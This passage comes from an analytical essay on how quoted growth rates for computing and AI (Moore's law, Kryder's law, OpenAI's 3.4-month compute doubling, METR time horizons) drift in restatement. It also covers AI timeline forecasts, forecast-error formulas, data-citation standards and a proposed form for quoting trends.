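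In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shifted most of the weight in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* away from time horizons. They doubted that any particular horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

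The forecast date still depends on the doubling time. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the latest model was ahead of the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for other researchers' judgement. A doubling time of two months would put the milestone in spring 2027, and 3.5 months would put it in November 2027. The choice of baseline also has a large effect. Without subtracting 1, uplift in the same surveys doubled only every 4.2 months.

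A one-year range is much narrower than 2028 to 2050, which supports the switch. But employees' reports of their own productivity are weaker evidence than timed tasks, as Eli Lifland and colleagues recognised. The three forecasters' medians ran from November 2027 to January 2030, and Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070.

The newest version, from 10 November 2026, changed the forecast again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In their August model, that result had less than a 4% chance even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. The whole group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated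 Coder, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

To see what the new estimate implied, Lifland and colleagues kept only the model's simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave a later date. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. METR's range for the total acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times, so a forecast that assumes 1.7 leaves out much of the uncertainty in the measurement. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors.

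The group's comparison of real progress with *AI 2027* shows how far these forecasts can move within a few months. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a July update raised this to about 75%. By November, the estimated speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The pace and speed-up comparisons use different metrics, so the change from behind schedule to ahead of it doesn't show that all AI progress suddenly accelerated. Sarma and colleagues found that influential forecasting models generally lack independent validation and called for open tests of how much the models' results depend on their assumptions.

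### Drift compared with ordinary forecast error

Even a rate that is measured and quoted correctly gives imperfect forecasts. *How predictable is technological progress?*, by Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, calculates the typical size of the errors using the records of 53 technologies. It models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a steady trend plus random shocks that add up over time, and tests the model by using earlier data in the records to forecast later data.

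In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error (the square of its typical size, measured in natural logarithms) is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the typical size of one year's shock, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of years of data behind it. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from error in the measured growth rate, which matters more as the forecast gets longer. Farmer and Lafond also found that successive shocks tend to be related, which makes real errors larger than the formula gives.

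The table compares ordinary error with two cases of drift. It assumes ten years of data and shocks of about 20% a year (σ = 0.2), chosen for illustration. The drift columns show how far a projection overshoots with a doubling time of 18 months instead of the correct 24 for Moore's law, and 13 months instead of the 23 that disk density averaged from 1956 to 2005.

| Years ahead | Ordinary error, factor either way | Moore's law, 18 for 24 months | Disk density, 13 for 23 months |
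|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 10 | 260 |

The misquoted version of Moore's law would be hard to detect from the first five years of results, because forecasts that use the correct rate often miss by as much. The drift becomes clearer after that. The error from the misquoted disk trend is larger than ordinary forecast error from the start. Averaging several forecasts that use the wrong rate doesn't cancel the drift, because it pushes them all in the same direction.

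Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes that the underlying growth rate stays constant, which isn't always true. Kryder's forecast of 40% annual growth in disk density was close to the average for the previous 49 years, but by 2025 it was too high by a factor of 43. With 49 years of data and the same 20% shocks, the formula gives a typical error of about a factor of 2.9 after 20 years. The actual error was three and a half times as large on a logarithmic scale, so the slowdown was almost certainly a real change in the trend rather than chance.

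## Citation and data practices that would prevent drift

Up to 2014, most of the error in the popular version of Kryder's law came from misquotation and was avoidable. More careful citation would not have revealed that growth in disk density was about to slow. Researchers, web engineers and climate scientists have already written rules for recording where a number came from. These rules cover most of the information people lose when they shorten a trend to one sentence, though they were not written with trend laws in mind.

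### What existing standards record

The *Joint Declaration of Data Citation Principles* (2014), from FORCE11, a group that works on how research is published and shared, includes two principles that bear directly on drift. One is that anyone whose claim relies on data should cite the data themselves, not just an article that repeats the number. The other is that the citation should let readers confirm that the data they retrieve later are the data the writer used. If a dataset has no version number, FORCE11 accepts the date of access instead.

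Several people have usually handled a popular number before a reader sees it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a format called PROV for recording that history. A PROV record lists things (such as a dataset or a web page), the activities that produced them, and the people or organisations responsible. It can also state that one thing is a revision of another or a quotation from it. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who spots an apparent error in a newspaper's crime chart. She uses the PROV record to trace the chart to a government dataset and learns which employee of a chart company compiled the chart.

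PROV treats each version of a web page as a separate thing. The primer describes a reader who quotes a fact from an article before its author changes it, and the record ties the quotation to the earlier version. Synced likewise quoted OpenAI's article on training compute before OpenAI changed the wording. The date of that change can't be determined from surviving copies. AI Impacts's post with the old wording and a copy with the new wording from Brain Networks Laboratory (2018), a research group that reposted the announcement, are both dated 17 May 2018. A PROV record would have included the time of the change, though it would not have shown whether anyone quoted the article faithfully.

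In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that machine learning datasets come with datasheets, like those that list the characteristics and test results of electronic components. They ask dataset creators how many items there are, whether the items are a sample and how they were chosen, when the data were collected, and what errors are known. For a trend, the answers would give the number of data points, how they were selected and when they were measured. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would require a datasheet before a training dataset enters an organisation's registry. Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets to track versions or provenance, or to prove what a dataset contains.

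Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, told scientists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to support each key finding with a "traceable account", a description in the same chapter of the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence. They also warned that estimates can become anchored on earlier values, and suggested that authors write down their own judgements before discussing them as a group. Ajeya Cotra's estimates became anchored in this way on "two doublings a year".

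US climate assessments also use traceable accounts. The National Academies' *Review of the Draft Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2023) commended them but asked for a more consistent framework for writing them, which suggests that even a large official assessment had trouble applying the practice evenly.

### Epoch AI's database and its confidence labels

Epoch AI already follows several of these practices in its public database, the source of most of the recent figures on training compute. Epoch AI's *Records* lists 3,731 models, of which 1,429 have an estimate of training compute, and staff explain in a notes field how they reached each estimate. For Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, the notes give two calculations. Multiplying chip-hours by chip speed and an assumed utilisation rate gives 7.7 × 10²³ operations, and counting operations from the model's size and training data gives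 8.4 × 10²³.

Each record also has a confidence label. Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines the labels as 90% intervals, with "Confident" meaning within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is labeled "Speculative" because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports about its training. Epoch's estimates imply a doubling every 5.6 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the GPT-4 estimate is too high by a factor of 31, the doubling time was 31 months. If it is too low by the same factor, the doubling time was 3.1 months. Writers often calculate a rate from two famous models, and such a rate is far more sensitive to one bad estimate than a rate fitted to dozens of models.

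Epoch's own pages restate its labels loosely. Epoch AI's *AI Models* describes "Confident" records as accurate within a factor of three but omits that about one in ten should fall outside that range. The same page defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release, while the field guide says the top five. Epoch AI's *Changelog* notes that staff "clarified" the rule in May 2025 but does not give the earlier rule.

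Version tracking is the weakest part of the database. Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains that the downloadable file changes daily and that staff often add compute estimates long after a model appears. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) suggests a citation with an access date, which meets FORCE11's minimum. But a reader who has the date can't recover that day's file unless somebody saved it. The changelog covers the documentation, not individual values. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* (2024) listed a "Last modified" date for every row, but the current list of fields doesn't include one.

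A saved copy of the data would have helped explain why O'Neill and colleagues got a shorter doubling time from Epoch's data than Epoch did. With the data files from both analyses, anyone could apply the two selection rules to the same models and see how much of the difference remained.

Copies of the database on other sites need the same care. DataHub lists about 21,000 entries for its copy, several times Epoch's own count. The file contains long text fields, so somebody may have counted lines instead of models. A better example of reuse is *Data Dictionary*, a small project's guide to its copy of Epoch's data, which marks which columns come straight from Epoch and which the project calculated itself, such as training cost per operation.

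### A short form for quoting a trend

The nine items below cover what a reader needs to check or project a trend. They combine the five parts of a trend statement with the records that the existing standards require. The entries describe OpenAI's measurement, which people usually quote as "AI compute doubles every 3.4 months".

| Item | Entry for OpenAI's trend |
|---|---|
| Metric and unit | Operations used to train one model, in petaflop/s-days, counting every addition or multiplication as one at any precision |
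| Doubling time and interval | 3.4 months, with no published interval |
| Measurement window | 2012 to 2017 |
| Selection rule | Well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough information for an estimate |
| Baseline | AlexNet, about 0.006 petaflop/s-days; compared with Moore's law at a two-year doubling |
| Number of data points | 15 |
| Data version | Corrected text of the May 2018 article, with no version number or date of correction |
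| Date checked | December 2026, when Epoch AI's rate for frontier language models was 5.2 months |
| Source data | The article's chart and appendix, with worked calculations for 11 of the 15 models |

Filling in the form exposes weaknesses in the measurement as well as in the quotation. OpenAI's figure has no interval, which matters because the fit has so few points. The best available guide to its uncertainty is Epoch's interval for the same years, 2.8 to 6.2 months. The four models without worked calculations include AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which steepened the line the most.

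The selection rule is also harder to apply than it looks. The chart includes DQN, DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari games, at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's appendix of modest-compute results includes a 2014 translation model that used 0.018, more than 600 times as much. Another researcher following the same rule could easily have chosen different models. For small datasets, the form should therefore link to the list of data points.

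A writer can keep the form in a note and print one sentence:

*From 2012 to 2017, the compute used to train the largest well-known AI models doubled about every 3.4 months.*

That is 19 words instead of six, but the extra words give the time window, the metric and the selection rule. The past tense keeps readers from taking the rate as current. If the reader needs today's rate, a second sentence can add Epoch's figure that the training compute of frontier language models has doubled about every five months since 2020.

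### Testing the practices on the earlier cases

Readers could have caught the 18-month version of Moore's law by checking his 1965 article or 1975 paper, since neither gives that rate. But reading only the 1975 paper would not have revealed that Moore had switched to the most complex chips. To notice that, readers would have had to write down each paper's rule for selecting chips and compare the two.

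Kryder's law also needed a calculation, because the article that named it gives no doubling time for disks. The calculation has to start from that article's numbers. *Network Computing* converted its own figures correctly, so a reader who checked only that conversion would have confirmed the wrong answer.

For computing power per dollar, the metric and unit are the form's most important fields. Nvidia's chart of a thousandfold gain switches number formats along the way, so no single unit fits. Anyone filling in the form would have to ask what the chart measures.

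OpenAI's 3.4-month figure passes both of the checks that work for Moore and Kryder, because it appears in the original article and matches the rate recalculated from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. The drift is in how restatements describe the figure. Catching it requires stating the metric, window and selection rule, along with a recent check date, which would lead the writer to the newer measurements. Requiring a link to the data would also have caught the claim that AI's computing power doubles every 100 days, because Zhu and colleagues cited no source for it.

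The metric should come first because an update can get everything else right and still be wrong. One online textbook replaced OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time with METR's seven months. Its log lists a new rate, window and source, all correct for METR's trend, but the metric was still training compute, which METR's trend does not measure.

Scaling laws have no doubling time or window, so the form has to change to fit them. In place of those two fields, a writer needs the formula with its constants and the range of compute over which researchers fitted it. The metric has to include the text on which they measured the loss and how they counted parameters, since the counting method alone changed the exponent in Pearce and Song's experiment. The selection rule becomes the family of models. According to Epoch's documentation, scaling laws can predict benchmark scores when developers scale "a given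 model family", but the link between compute and scores is looser across families.

A short, true version might read, "Within a family of language models, prediction error has fallen smoothly as training compute grew, over the range tested, but each tenfold increase in compute has reduced it by less than the one before." Altman's sentence about intelligence has no unit, so it would fail on the first line of the form.

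METR already does much of what the form requires. It labels its results "Time Horizon 1.0" and "Time Horizon 1.1", links to the raw data and code, and keeps a dated log of changes. Both versions gave the same long-run rate, so a version label can't identify a doubling time without the window. The label also needs a date. METR corrected its curve fitting on 3 March 2026 but kept the name 1.1, so a writer who quoted Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in late February and another who quoted it in April could both cite version 1.1 and give different numbers.

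### A careful restatement from July 2026

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) show in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that a restatement can be brief and still keep its qualifications. They write that the length of tasks AI systems can complete at 50% reliability has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the doubling may have sped up in 2024. They specify that length is measured in human working time and that the tasks are mainly software and research engineering. They add that horizons at higher reliability are much shorter, and that AI on this measure is behind human professionals and catching up, which many readers of METR's chart miss.

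The passage gives no interval, data version or check date. It cites only METR's 2025 work, although METR had published new estimates in January and corrected them in March. The passage's figure for the 80% horizon, about a quarter of the 50% horizon, comes from an analysis of the 2025 data. In METR's later figures for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

The abstract gives the seven-month doubling in a sentence that begins "Between 2023 and 2026", but METR measured that rate from 2019. METR's January estimate for models since 2023 was 4.3 months. Over three years, doubling every seven months gives 35-fold growth, while doubling every 4.3 months gives about 330-fold. The body of the paper describes the measurement correctly a few pages later, so the window evidently changed when the description was shortened for the abstract.

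### Evidence that such rules work

Medical journals have long required references, yet reviews by Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in quotation accuracy since the 1980s. This suggests that requiring citations without checking them does little to reduce quotation errors. Comparing each reference with its source before publication would be a stronger remedy, though the reviews did not test it.

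Corrections at the source reach few of the people who have already copied the number. OpenAI corrected its comparison with Moore's law, but iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* still has the original comparison. The article also describes the growth as an increase in performance, though OpenAI wrote about compute. Most articles that cited papers debunking scientific myths misused them, so even readers who find a correction may misuse it. With a version or date beside the copied number, later readers would at least know that the source might have changed.

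Software could check far more quotations than editors can, but its usefulness depends on its error rate and on how common misquotations are. Epoch uses a language model to label the number format used to train each AI model, and it was wrong 4% of the time on a test set of 192 models. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Checking whether a source supports a sentence is probably harder, so 4% is an optimistic assumption for a citation checker.

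Suppose such a checker checks 1,000 quotations, of which 80 are seriously wrong, as in the medical studies, and misjudges 4% of both the good and the bad ones. It catches 77 of the 80 but also flags 37 sound ones, so about a third of its warnings are false. With an 8% error rate, half of them are. Even so, an editor could save much time at the 4% rate by reading 114 flagged quotations instead of 1,000. An author who lets the software correct the text without reviewing the changes would introduce new errors, much as the textbook's assistant did.

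Even a perfect citation checker would miss several of these cases. It would confirm that the figure in "AI compute doubles every 3.4 months" matches OpenAI's article. It would have nothing to compare when a speech or company web page gives no source. Arithmetic is easier to check automatically, and a few lines of code would have caught the mismatch between the two growth figures in Zhu and colleagues' sentence.

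### Cost, brevity and responsibility

Most of the work of documentation falls on the people who make a measurement, and they need to do it only once. That work can be substantial. Epoch has a dedicated team and has still estimated training compute for only 38% of the models in its database. Gebru and colleagues advise against automating documentation, even though it takes longer by hand, because they want dataset creators to reflect on each answer. Someone quoting OpenAI's trend, however, can fill in the form from a single article in a few minutes. A casual remark may not need even that much documentation, but a five-year projection does, because an error in the doubling time compounds.

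Short statements are harder, because a headline or slide has no room for nine items. The climate scientists' guidance is to keep findings "general enough to reflect the underlying evidence" without losing their meaning, which is a reasonable standard here. If only a few details fit, they should be the dates and the name of the thing measured. "Training compute for the largest AI models doubled every 3.4 months, 2012–2017" fits on a slide. The interval, data version and check date can go in a note, provided the note stays with the slide.

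One objection to these practices is that nobody is responsible for the popular version of a trend law, and the objection has no complete answer. OpenAI's opening sentence specified "the largest AI training runs" and "since 2012", and people dropped both. Original authors can publish a one-sentence version and keep it up to date, as Intel eventually did for Moore's law, but they can't make anyone use it.

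Forecasters are in a better position to act because they choose the number a model uses and their results depend on it. In Fogelson and colleagues' published code, a comment on the line that sets METR's doubling time could have recorded the metric, the window, the data version and the date of the last check. To fill in the date, they would have had to open METR's page, where version 1.1 had replaced version 1.0 months before their paper appeared.
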